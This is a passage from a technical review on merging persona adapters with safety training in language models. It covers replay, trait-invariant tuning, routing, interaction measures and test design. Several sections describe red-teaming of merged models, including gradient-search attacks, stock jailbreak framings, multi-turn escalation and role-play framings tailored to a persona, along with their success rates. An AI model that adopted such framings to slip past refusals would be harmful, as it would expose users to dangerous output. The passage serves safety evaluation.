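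Two details of the method may explain this. The second stage used DPO with the safety-trained model as its reference, which discouraged large departures from that model. The helpfulness and safety scores in the training data were also almost unrelated, so training the model to prefer helpful answers did not teach it to prefer dangerous ones. Persona training could do the same by starting DPO from the safe assistant and checking that the preferred answers are no less safe than the rejected ones. The later fine-tuning on in-character transcripts is riskier, because ordinary fine-tuning has no reference model to limit how far the model changes.

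Training for safety and helpfulness at the same time did not remove the trade-off between them. Across all of Plaut's training configurations, safer models were less helpful, and the jointly trained models fell on the same trend line as the rest. Yet the training data included agents that did well on both goals, for example by gathering information and then offering the user clear options.

*Mix Data or Merge Models? Optimizing for Diverse Multi-Task Learning* (2024) found that merging and joint training reduced harmful output by similar amounts. Supervised training on a mixture with 15% safety data reduced it by 56.6%, while merging separately trained models with SLERP reduced it by 58.2%. With DPO, the reductions were 54.7% for the mixture and 57.8% for SLERP merging. Linear merging did about 6% worse than the mixture on safety, so the merging method mattered more than the choice between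 mixing and merging.

For personas, the training text may matter as much as the order. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests in Persona Cartography, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. In that pilot, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on ten sets of text, each high or low in one Big Five trait, and it resisted jailbreaks best after training on the low-agreeableness set. Perhaps the disagreeable speakers in that set refuse requests more often. A trait's name therefore isn't enough to predict how training on it will affect refusals.

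### Replaying safety examples

A cheap compromise between sequential and joint training is to mix a few safety examples into the later run. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to each task's 5,000: 350 harmful requests with refusals, and 150 harmless requests that looked suspicious, with proper answers. The loss was

task loss + β · (loss on the supplied answers) + α · (distance from the original model's logits)

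The second term trains the model to give the supplied answers, and the third keeps its predictions on the same examples close to what they were before task training.

On Mistral, training on the supplied answers alone left the attack success rate 51.1 points below the original model's, but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points on a difficult set of harmless requests. Matching the logits alone lowered attack success by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. For attack success to fall by 51.1 points, more than half the attacks must have succeeded against the original model, so training on the supplied answers added a lot of new safety behavior as well as preserving what was there.

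Matching logits therefore suits a developer who wants to add a persona without changing the assistant's current refusals. However, the original model's predictions include its ordinary tone, so a pirate persona might learn to stop talking like a pirate whenever it refuses. Including in-character refusals among the supplied answers could prevent this, but might increase over-refusal.

### Attaching an old persona to a new safe model

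Developers also face a question of order when they update the safety training under an existing persona. Suppose that an adapter a was trained on a model with safety update s₁, and the new model has s₂. Then

base + s₂ + a = (base + s₁ + a) + (s₂ − s₁)

Reusing the adapter is therefore equivalent to merging the old persona model with the change in safety training.

Persona Cartography tested its adapters on mixtures of the raw and instruction-tuned models, and they still worked on a mixture only 25% of the way to the finished assistant. This is encouraging, because removing three-quarters of an assistant's training is presumably a bigger change than most safety revisions. But the mixtures all lay on the line between two closely related models, and new safety training may move the weights in another direction. The test also measured traits, not refusals, so it can't show whether new safety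 training still works when an old persona adapter is applied.

Results for task adapters are less favourable. In *ReLoRA* (2026), an old adapter performed worse on every updated base than on the original base, and the size of the drop depended on the kind of update.

If the architecture changes, the old adapter may not fit. *Heirloom* (2026) describes personal adapters on a phone, each with 17.4 million parameters, for a model with 1.7 billion. The replacement model has fewer layers, and three in four of them use a different form of attention, so the adapter's matrices have nowhere to attach. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) converts adapters between model families without any training data by aligning the main directions of the two models' weights. It reports good transfer among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, but transferring skills successfully doesn't guarantee that the new model will refuse when it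 should.

It is safer to preserve a persona through its constitution and training data and treat the adapter as disposable. Preference pairs written entirely by a teacher model, as in Persona Cartography, can train any new student. Pairs whose rejected answers came from the old student are less suitable, and the new student has to write its own transcripts for the second stage.

### Training for both at once

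Joint training lets a model practise refusing in character, which it may never do if persona and safety are trained separately. Zhao and colleagues had partial success with this approach for role-play. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduces the character during the first stage of training and later fine-tunes on examples that express the persona directly. Its mixtures each contain 300,000 examples, of which between 0 and 60% concern safety, so the 60% mixture has only 120,000 ordinary examples.

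A company with a single character has little reason to keep it separate from the rest of the model's training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection trained safety and its assistant's identity in the same programme. Handwritten and synthetic examples introduced the identity, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for keeping it, even when users tried to change it.

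Everyone else has difficulty getting suitable data. Farn and colleagues note that the original safety data for released models are rarely available, and that substitutes written by other models may be of poor quality or shift the behaviour of the model trained on them.

### Training safety to ignore the trait

Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, proposed trait-invariant safety tuning, which needs requests but no supplied answers. The model receives a request x together with a trait τ in its system prompt, such as "You are bold, outgoing, and act decisively without hesitation." Training then moves its response towards that of a frozen copy that received the request without the trait:

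minimise the average of d( f(x, τ), f₀(x, no trait) )

Here f is some output or internal state of the model in training, f₀ is the same quantity in the frozen copy, and d measures the difference. Cao tried matching the written answer, the next-word probabilities and the activations at one layer. A narrower version did best on most measures. It matches the activations h only along four directions, the rows of U:

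‖(h(x, τ) − h₀(x, no trait)) Uᵀ‖² / ‖h₀(x, no trait)‖²

To find these directions, Cao measured how each of 12 traits shifted the activations on harmful requests. The four directions captured 77% to 79% of the variation among the shifts. If the variation had been spread evenly over all 11 possible directions, four would have captured 36%.

The training set had 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. The traits included roles such as an unfiltered AI, professions such as a librarian, and personality traits such as agreeableness. Cao measured how often a trait changed whether the model refused or answered. This flip rate is more revealing than the overall refusal rate, which stays the same if a trait adds ten refusals and removes ten others.

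| Model | Flips on harmful requests, before | After | Flips on harmless requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.4% | 5.7% | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.1% | 4.0% | 21.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 18.1% | 4.7% | 20.3% | 7.7% |

For three further traits left out of training, flip rates fell from 9.3–19.1% to 3.5–8.7%. Refusal of harmful requests rose by 3.5 to 14.8 points while over-refusal changed by less than 2 points, so the models weren't simply refusing everything more often. General ability barely changed. The choice of directions also mattered, since with four random directions Llama's over-refusal rose from 14% to 22%.

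One request was for a persuasive article giving a false account of how the Korean War began. The original Llama refused without a trait, but wrote the article under eight of the 12 traits, including conscientious and empathetic. After tuning, it refused under all 12 traits.

These traits were all prompted, and Cao didn't test a persona adapter. Prompts may be the easier case, because their effects can wear off during a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a prompted persona at first answered more harmful requests than usual, but gradually moved back towards their normal behaviour.

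Cao also reports no measure of whether the traits still showed after tuning. A model could get a low flip rate by ignoring its persona. Matching the written answer risks this most, because it teaches a bold character to write exactly what a model with no character would write.

The method could be extended to adapters by attaching a randomly chosen persona adapter at each training step and updating only the safety adapter. This would train the safety adapter with many personas without tying it to one, and would leave the persona files unchanged. Matching activations at one layer might not be enough, because a persona adapter also changes later layers. Matching the next-word probabilities would cover the whole model. The developer would need to hold back some persona adapters for testing, as Cao did with traits.

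### Running one adapter at a time

Two adapters can't interfere in the weights if only one is active. A router, usually a small classifier, could send ordinary requests to the persona adapter and suspicious ones to a safety adapter, or to the safe model with no adapter.

The result then depends on the router. Suppose that the safety adapter refuses 98% of harmful requests, the persona model refuses 75%, and the router recognises 95% of harmful requests. If the ones it misses are typical, the system refuses

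0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 75% = 96.9%

But harmful requests that get past the router are probably well disguised, and may get past the persona model too. If the persona model refuses none of them, the total falls to 93.1%. The router can also mistake harmless requests for harmful ones, so a user who asks a cheerful persona how to kill a computer process may suddenly get a reply that is out of character. Switching adapters mid-conversation can also leave stored activations from the previous adapter, the problem that Das and Roy tried to reduce with orthogonal training.

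Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, built a simple switch called PRISM, unrelated to the merge repair of the same name. A model answered its own practice questions with and without one of 12 expert personas, then compared the two answers in both orders of presentation. The persona answer won only if the model preferred it both times. The researchers used these winning answers to train a single adapter for all 12 personas, plus a gate that uses the first layer's output to turn the adapter on or off for each request, without choosing among the personas.

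For Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM's gate activated the adapter on about 6% of general-knowledge questions and 73% to 78% of safety prompts. The MMLU score stayed at 71.7%, compared with 67.4% when the adapter was always on, and the average refusal rate on three safety benchmarks rose from 60.3% to 63.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was 52.9% with or without PRISM. The personas included a safety monitor, so it made sense to activate the adapter on harmful requests. If a persona weakened refusals, the gate would have to learn to keep the adapter off for those requests.

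Some systems described as routing actually blend adapters. Dan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *P-Tailor*, gave Llama-2-7b-chat 16 small adapters and a router that weights them according to the Big Five trait the user selects. For a given trait the weights ωⱼ never change, so the model runs with

W + Σ ωⱼBⱼAⱼ

which is a merge, though one whose parts trained together. On a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the average gap between high-trait and low-trait settings was 3.72 points, compared with 3.28 for ten separately trained adapters. Training together helped somewhat, but Dan and colleagues measured only personality, not safety.

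Blending adapters also doesn't reliably produce behaviour that none of them has learned. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where those spouses lived, then asked where a person's spouse lived. Accuracy stayed below 10% when they combined only these two, and success required a third adapter trained on the full question. Refusing in character is probably easier than chaining two facts, but including a few in-character refusals in the training data is still a sensible precaution.

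### Choosing a method

The amount of training required depends largely on the number of personas and the frequency of updates. The last column below shows how many training runs, including the new safety run, a company that already has ten personas would need to replace its safety training. These counts are correct only if old persona adapters still work wherever the method reuses them, which the company would have to test.

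| Method | Number of personas | Base or safety updates | Data needed | Runs for ten personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge separate updates | Many | Frequent | None for the merge itself | 1 |
| Train the persona last | Several | Occasional | Persona data, ideally with safety examples | 11 |
| Train safety last | Few | Occasional | Safety data | 10 |
| Train both together | One or a few | Rare | Persona and safety data | 10 |
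| Trait-invariant tuning, extended to adapters (untested) | Many | Frequent | Harmful and harmless requests, existing persona adapters | 1 |
| Switch between adapters | Many | Frequent | Labelled requests for the router | 1, plus the router if it needs retraining |

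## Testing the combined model

Whichever method developers choose, they have to test the combined model itself, even if its parts tested well. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that adapters that are harmless alone can be unsafe together. Tests of the combined model can still mislead, because the text wrapped around a prompt can hide an interaction between two updates, and a fixed list of harmful requests can make a fragile model look safe.

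### Measuring interaction across a grid of coefficients

Zhu and colleagues measured how far merged models depart from simple addition. They trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths, code, general instructions and safe responses, with three random seeds for each task. They rescaled the adapters to the same norm so that differences in size would not affect the comparison. For each pair of adapters, they varied both coefficients from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2 and ran the model at all 49 combinations. In 13 of these, at least one coefficient is zero, which gives the base model or a single-adapter model, and the other 36 are merges.

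For each merge they predicted the logits ℓ of the first token (word or word fragment) of the answer:

predicted ℓ(a, b) = ℓ(a, 0) + ℓ(0, b) − ℓ(0, 0)

where a and b are the two coefficients. This is the additive formula from the four-model comparison, applied to every possible first token instead of a refusal rate. The prediction uses each adapter's measured effect at the strength in question. If doubling one adapter's coefficient less than doubles its effect, that does not count as interaction.

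The researchers converted the logits to probabilities and compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The interaction ratio is

R = average JSD(merged model, prediction) / average JSD(merged model, base)

with both averages taken over 60 prompts and the 36 merges. A ratio of 0 means that the effects add perfectly.

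| Prompts | R, code + maths | R, code + safety | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 |

JSD grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a ratio of 8.5% corresponds to a prediction error about 29% as large as the merged model's total movement away from the base.

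The code and safety adapters interacted more than the code and maths adapters on code prompts, but hardly more on maths prompts. This is partly because the measure divides interaction by the merged model's distance from the base. On maths prompts, the code and safety merge had 2.4 times as much absolute interaction as the code and maths merge, but it had also moved 2.3 times as far from the base (both measured in JSD), so the ratios were almost equal.

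For comparison, combining a code adapter with a random direction of the same norm gave a ratio of only 0.1% to 0.5%. Combining two code adapters from different seeds gave 9.3% on code prompts, slightly more than combining code and safety. Zhu and colleagues had expected two adapters for the same task to add almost perfectly. They point out that such a merge pushes the model twice as far in one direction, so the figure reflects both the adapters' similarity and the model's curvature, and they use it only as an upper reference.

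Before training adapters for summarisation and translation, the researchers also predicted that pairing either one with safety or general instructions would cause more interaction than pairing it with maths. All eight comparisons matched the prediction when averaged over six kinds of prompt. The pairs share adapters, so this is weaker evidence than eight independent successes. A result this good would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

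A persona, like general instruction training, affects how a model answers almost everything, so a persona adapter and a safety adapter may well interact strongly too. The interaction could also appear on unexpected prompts. For safety and translation, the ratio reached 38.7% on summarisation prompts, which neither adapter was trained on. A developer who tests only small talk and harmful requests might therefore miss the prompts where the persona and safety adapters interact most.

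The ratio cannot replace a refusal test because it covers only the first token. A pirate persona that opens every reply with "Ahoy" would change the first token's probabilities a great deal, whether it went on to help or refuse. The ratio also has no sign, so it can't show whether an interaction makes refusal more or less likely. Zhu and colleagues did not measure harmful answers or over-refusal.

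### Why a template can hide an interaction

Developers usually train and test assistants with a template, standard text placed around the user's request. Zhu and colleagues presented 60 public code prompts in three ways and again compared the interaction ratio for code and safety with the ratio for code and maths.

| Presentation of the same prompts | Difference in R, in points |
|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 |
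| The instruction template used in training the adapters | 0.3 |
| Qwen's own chat template, not used in training the adapters | 12.5 |

The training template made the difference almost disappear. The researchers had predicted that the chat template would reduce it too, but it increased it.

In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) traced the drop in the ratio to its denominator. Both adapters had learned to respond inside the training template, so adding the template moved the merged model much further from the base. The denominator rose about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the absolute interaction did not shrink. For example, an interaction of 0.002 is 8% of 0.025 but 0.6% of 0.32.

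Two other instruction templates had the same effect. A passage of similar length without an instruction increased both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio did not consistently fall. The template's meaning evidently matters more than its length, presumably because the adapters learned to treat an instruction as the cue for their task.

This concealment depends on the number of adapters. Under the same kind of template, the ratio was 0.3% with two adapters, 19.8% with four and 82.1% with six. Combining five trait adapters with a safety adapter also makes six, so the two-adapter result may not apply to that mixture.

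It's less clear that the hidden interaction does any harm. Zhu and colleagues ran the merged models on two sets of programming tasks and compared the interaction's effect on the share of tasks solved between the pairs. The effect differed by 4.1 points on one set (interval −2.4 to 12.6) and by about zero on the other. They conclude that benchmarks can miss interference, but we would also expect this result if the interaction had little effect on whether the code worked.

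Zhu's later experiments favour the second explanation. He merged six adapters at a coefficient of 1.5, which lowered scores on simple coding tasks to between 0.19 and 0.67, compared with about 0.9 for the code adapter alone. He then removed the interaction between the adapters in several late layers by forcing the activations there to equal the sum of the adapters' separate effects, for the prompt and every generated token. The scores were still only 0.25 to 0.39, so the separate effects must have caused most of the damage. The size of the updates mattered more than the interaction. In a merge of three adapters on a 7-billion-weight model, raising the coefficients from 1 to 1.5 and then 2 increased the average loss in coding score from 10.5% to 14.7% and then 30.2%.

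A persona developer can therefore use the interaction ratio to find prompts to examine more closely, but shouldn't reject a merge because of it. Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing the merge with a control pair that shares one adapter and has the same norms. For a persona, the natural control is the same safety update merged with a control adapter. They also recommend prompts without a template, which are a useful extra check. The main safety test should use the product's template, because all its users' requests reach the model in that template.

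### Fixed requests and adaptive attacks

A model can refuse every request on a standard list and still comply when someone rephrases one. Ma and colleagues, whose study also introduced SubSafe-Merge, built SkillSafe-Bench to measure this difference in merged models. They first presented 400 harmful requests exactly as written. They then tried stronger attacks on a random 50 of these, including an automated search that uses the model's gradients, stock jailbreak framings, and another language model acting as the attacker.

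Merges with a maths adapter looked similarly safe on the fixed requests, with attack success rates of 10% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B at a coefficient of 0.6. Under the gradient search, the rate was 28% to 38% for the Qwen merges, depending on the coefficient, and 6% to 12% for the Llama merges. Under the stock framings, it was 66% to 76% for Qwen and 22% to 24% for Llama.

The table compares four other results at the same coefficient, before and after merging in the maths adapter. "Framings" means the attacker tried all six stock framings and kept the answer that looked least like a refusal.

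| Model | Fixed requests, before | Fixed requests, after | Framings, before | Framings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

Gemma did best on the fixed requests, but the framings succeeded more than half the time. The weakness mostly existed before the merge. The larger Qwen model may be the exception, since successful attacks on it rose from 27 to 35 out of 50. But a difference that large between two independent samples of 50 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

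A developer needs to run the same attacks on the combined model and on the safe model without the persona. Testing only the combined model could easily lead the developer to blame the persona for a weakness that the safe model already had. If both models fail equally often, the developer needs a more robust safe model, and changing the persona or the merging method is unlikely to help.

No single type of attack was reliable for every model. With the Gemma merge, the gradient search succeeded on only 4% of requests, compared with 60% for the framings. With unmerged Qwen2.5-7B, a gradually escalating multi-turn attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 76% for the framings. Ma and colleagues used a small attacker model for the multi-turn attack, so a stronger one might do better. A failed attack shows only that this attack did not work with this much effort.

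Very strong attacks have the opposite problem, because they can succeed on safe models as well as unsafe ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the value of an attack as a test depends on how differently it affects safe and unsafe models, not on how often it succeeds. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones, a failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe model. If it succeeds 90% of the time on both, a failed attempt gives the developer no evidence about whether the model is safe. Similarly, if an attack already succeeds on 76% of requests without the persona, the persona could cause new failures on only the remaining 24%. It is better to include some attacks that the safe model usually resists.

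None of the merges in SkillSafe-Bench contained a persona adapter. Personas may be more vulnerable to some attacks than maths skills, because many jailbreaks ask the model to play a role, which is close to what persona training teaches. Su and colleagues framed harmful requests to suit each trained character, which is a good approach for this part of the test.

### A test plan

The full comparison needs six models: the base, the persona alone, the safety update alone, both together, a control adapter alone, and the control adapter with the safety update. A developer who starts from a released assistant can usually test only the assistant alone, the assistant with the persona, and the assistant with the control. Every model gets the same requests.

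| Test | Requests | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | A fixed set covering several kinds of harm | Share of harmful answers |
| Attacks | At least two types, including role-play that suits the persona | Share of harmful answers |
| Harmless requests | Ordinary requests and ones that merely look suspicious | Share of refusals |
| Trait | Everyday prompts that don't mention the trait | Trait score from a judge that doesn't know which model answered |
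| General ability | Knowledge, maths and instruction-following tests | Share correct |
| Long conversations | Requests from the tests above, placed early and late in a conversation | Harmful answers, refusals and trait scores |
| Prompt format | A smaller sample with the product's template, the training template and no template | Harmful answers, refusals and trait scores |

The test has to use exactly the coefficients and settings the developer will deploy. Refusals can return suddenly between coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4, as they did with the obedient character AOA, so results at one strength may not hold at another. Testing with a prompt that describes the persona can't replace testing with the adapter, since the same character can be safe when prompted and dangerous when steered. Del Pinal and colleagues merged each adapter into the model before testing it, which is sensible if the product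 will also run on merged weights.

Small differences in settings can spoil a test without producing an error message. The project behind *Personality in weight space* had to discard three runs because Qwen3.5's chat template switches on step-by-step reasoning by default and the researchers had not turned it off. Saving the full text sent to the model, along with the coefficients and generation settings, makes this kind of mistake easier to find.

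Most of the measurements rely on another language model as a judge, so the judge needs testing too. Ma and colleagues used two judge models and counted an answer as harmful only if both labelled it harmful. This rule matched the researchers' own labels on 84% of a 100-answer sample. Its agreement score, corrected for chance, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. The better judge scored 0.78 and the other only 0.42, so requiring both to agree was worse than using the better one alone.

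Judge errors can also look like a safety improvement. Merging in the maths adapter seemed to make Qwen and Llama safer on the fixed requests, but most of the apparent gain came from requests about copyrighted text. The judges had counted many answers to these requests as harmful, although a check found no verbatim copying in them. Del Pinal and colleagues left copyright requests out of their scores. For personas, the hand-labelled sample should include many refusals in character, such as jokes, poetry and partial answers, so that the developer can check whether the judge recognises them.

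A questionnaire alone isn't enough to measure traits. *Personality in weight space* found that the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B had a strong tendency to agree with questionnaire statements, so an adapter could change the score just by making the model agree more or less. *Persona Cartography* combined multiple-choice trait tests with a judge model calibrated against a human-validated panel. Using both helps catch a model that describes itself as warm but doesn't write warmly.

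Testing long conversations matters because a persona's strength can change as they go on. *Persistent Personas?* tested seven models with prompted personas over more than 100 rounds. The personas faded, especially when the user wanted help with a task. The study used each dialogue as the context for standard test questions. A persona developer can do the same with harmful and harmless requests, for instance after 1, 15 and 100 turns. An adapter that kept its effect for 15 turns in *Persona Cartography* may not keep it for 100.

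The developer should also choose the pass mark before seeing any results, because it is tempting to relax it once a likeable persona has narrowly failed. Ma and colleagues had planned to report a general gap between fixed requests and attacks only if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap varied too much between models, so they reported that variation instead and disclosed the change of plan. A persona might pass if harmful answers rise by no more than 2 points, over-refusal rises by no more than 3 points, and the trait keeps at least 80% of its effect. The right numbers depend on the product.

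### How many requests are enough

The number of requests depends on the smallest deterioration that the developer wants to detect. Suppose the safe model gives harmful answers to 10% of a difficult set of requests, and the developer wants to notice if a persona raises this to 15%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and each model gets its own sample, the number of requests per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

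The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power). With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

AdvBench has 520 requests, somewhat short of this. With one answer to each of the 240 HarmBench requests that Del Pinal and colleagues used, a test would reliably detect a rise from 10% only if the rate reached at least about 19%. With 50 requests, the rate would have to reach about 32%.

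The starting rate affects these figures. *Capable but Careless* (2026) studies whether computer-using agents leak private information. It reports that, at its leakage rates, 50 cases per group can detect a difference of 17.2 points with 80% power, and 117 cases can detect 11.7 points.

Small samples also leave a single model's rate of harmful answers very uncertain. One Llama merge in SkillSafe-Bench gave harmful answers to 5 of 50 requests under the gradient search, and Ma and colleagues put the 95% interval at 4% to 21%. Fifty requests are enough to detect a collapse in safety, but not to choose between two personas that both seem acceptable.

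Giving both models the same requests reduces the number needed, because the developer can see which answers changed. Suppose harmful answers rise from 10% to 15%, with 7% of requests going from a safe answer to a harmful one and 2% going the other way. A paired test then needs about 280 requests instead of 680. If 10% change for the worse and 5% for the better, it needs about 470. The saving is largest when the persona changes few decisions, so it helps to first use a small sample to measure the flip rate, which Cao used for prompted traits.

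Ma and colleagues used this kind of pairing to compare fixed requests with the gradient search. For the Qwen and maths merge at a coefficient of 0.6, eight requests got a safe answer as written and a harmful one under attack, and none changed in the other direction. If both directions were equally likely, all eight would go the same way only 0.8% of the time. Even 50 requests can give a clear result if the effect is large and consistent.

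Several answers to the same request are worth less than answers to different requests. Del Pinal and colleagues sampled five answers to each of their 240 requests, or 1,200 in all. If answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, these carry about as much information as

1,200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 400

independent answers. Repeated sampling is still worthwhile, because it can find requests that the model refuses only some of the time. A user who gets a refusal can simply ask again.

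Estimating an interaction takes more data than comparing two models, because the formula combines four uncertain rates. With the refusal rates in the earlier log-odds example, testing each model on 680 separate requests would leave an uncertainty of about ±0.7 in the interaction. Most of that uncertainty comes from the safety-only model, which would fail only about 12 times. Harder requests would help more than additional easy ones, because the developer can't measure a model's failure rate well unless it fails reasonably often.

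The same difficulty affects very rare harms. Kaur compares how likely a test is to find no failures at two possible failure rates, one half the other. With 520 requests, this result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A tenfold difference takes 458 requests for the first pair of rates and about 4,600 for the second. A developer can therefore show with a few hundred requests that a persona doesn't cause frequent failures, but needs other evidence, such as attacks by experts on the most dangerous subjects, to assess catastrophic ones.

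A company that tests many personas also has to expect false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing ten harmless personas has a 40% chance of producing at least one. When a persona fails narrowly, it makes sense to retest it on a new set of requests before retraining it.

### From failures to likely causes

When a test fails, the pattern of results across the models usually suggests where to look for the cause. The table is meant for developers who have run the full comparison.

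| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Trait, refusals and general ability all get much worse | Wrong base version, faulty adapter or updates that are too large | Check the configuration file and norms, then halve the coefficients |
| Refusals survive but the trait nearly disappears | Persona update too weak beside the safety update | Compare the norms and raise the persona's coefficient |
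| Persona and control adapters weaken refusals equally | The training pipeline | Add refusals to the persona's training data |
| The persona weakens refusals but the control doesn't | The character | Rewrite the constitution |
| Refusals fall much more in the combined model than the separate effects predict | Interaction between the updates | Train one update with the other in place |
| Refusals rise for harmful and harmless requests alike | A general increase in caution | Reduce the safety coefficient or train on harmless requests that look suspicious |
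| Fixed requests are fine but attacks succeed, with or without the persona | A weakness in the original assistant | Improve the assistant's safety training |
| Refusals fall but harmful answers don't rise | Safe partial answers, or refusals that the judge doesn't recognise | Read a sample by hand |
| Results in the product differ from the tests | Different template, coefficients or settings | Compare the full text and settings in both |

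The checks in the first row are worth doing before the others. They are quick, and Aharon and colleagues found that including adapters with the wrong base version or a near-zero norm inflates measured interference by about 10 points.

Lowering the persona's coefficient is also a useful experiment, even if the developer would rather keep the persona at full strength. If refusals recover while most of the trait remains, a weaker setting may solve the problem. If the trait and the loss of refusals shrink together, the character itself may be the cause. However, the pipeline's side effects also shrink with the coefficient, so the developer first has to rule them out with the control adapter.

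An interaction can occur even if the character doesn't conflict with safety. Suppose the persona lowers the log-odds of refusing a harmful request by 0.5 when added to the base and by 1.5 when added to the safety-trained model, so the interaction is −1.0. If the control adapter lowers them by 0.4 and 1.3, its interaction is −0.9, and nearly all of the persona's interaction would have occurred with any adapter from the same pipeline. Rewriting the constitution would then help very little, and the developer should instead change the training recipe or train the persona on the safe model with refusals in its data.
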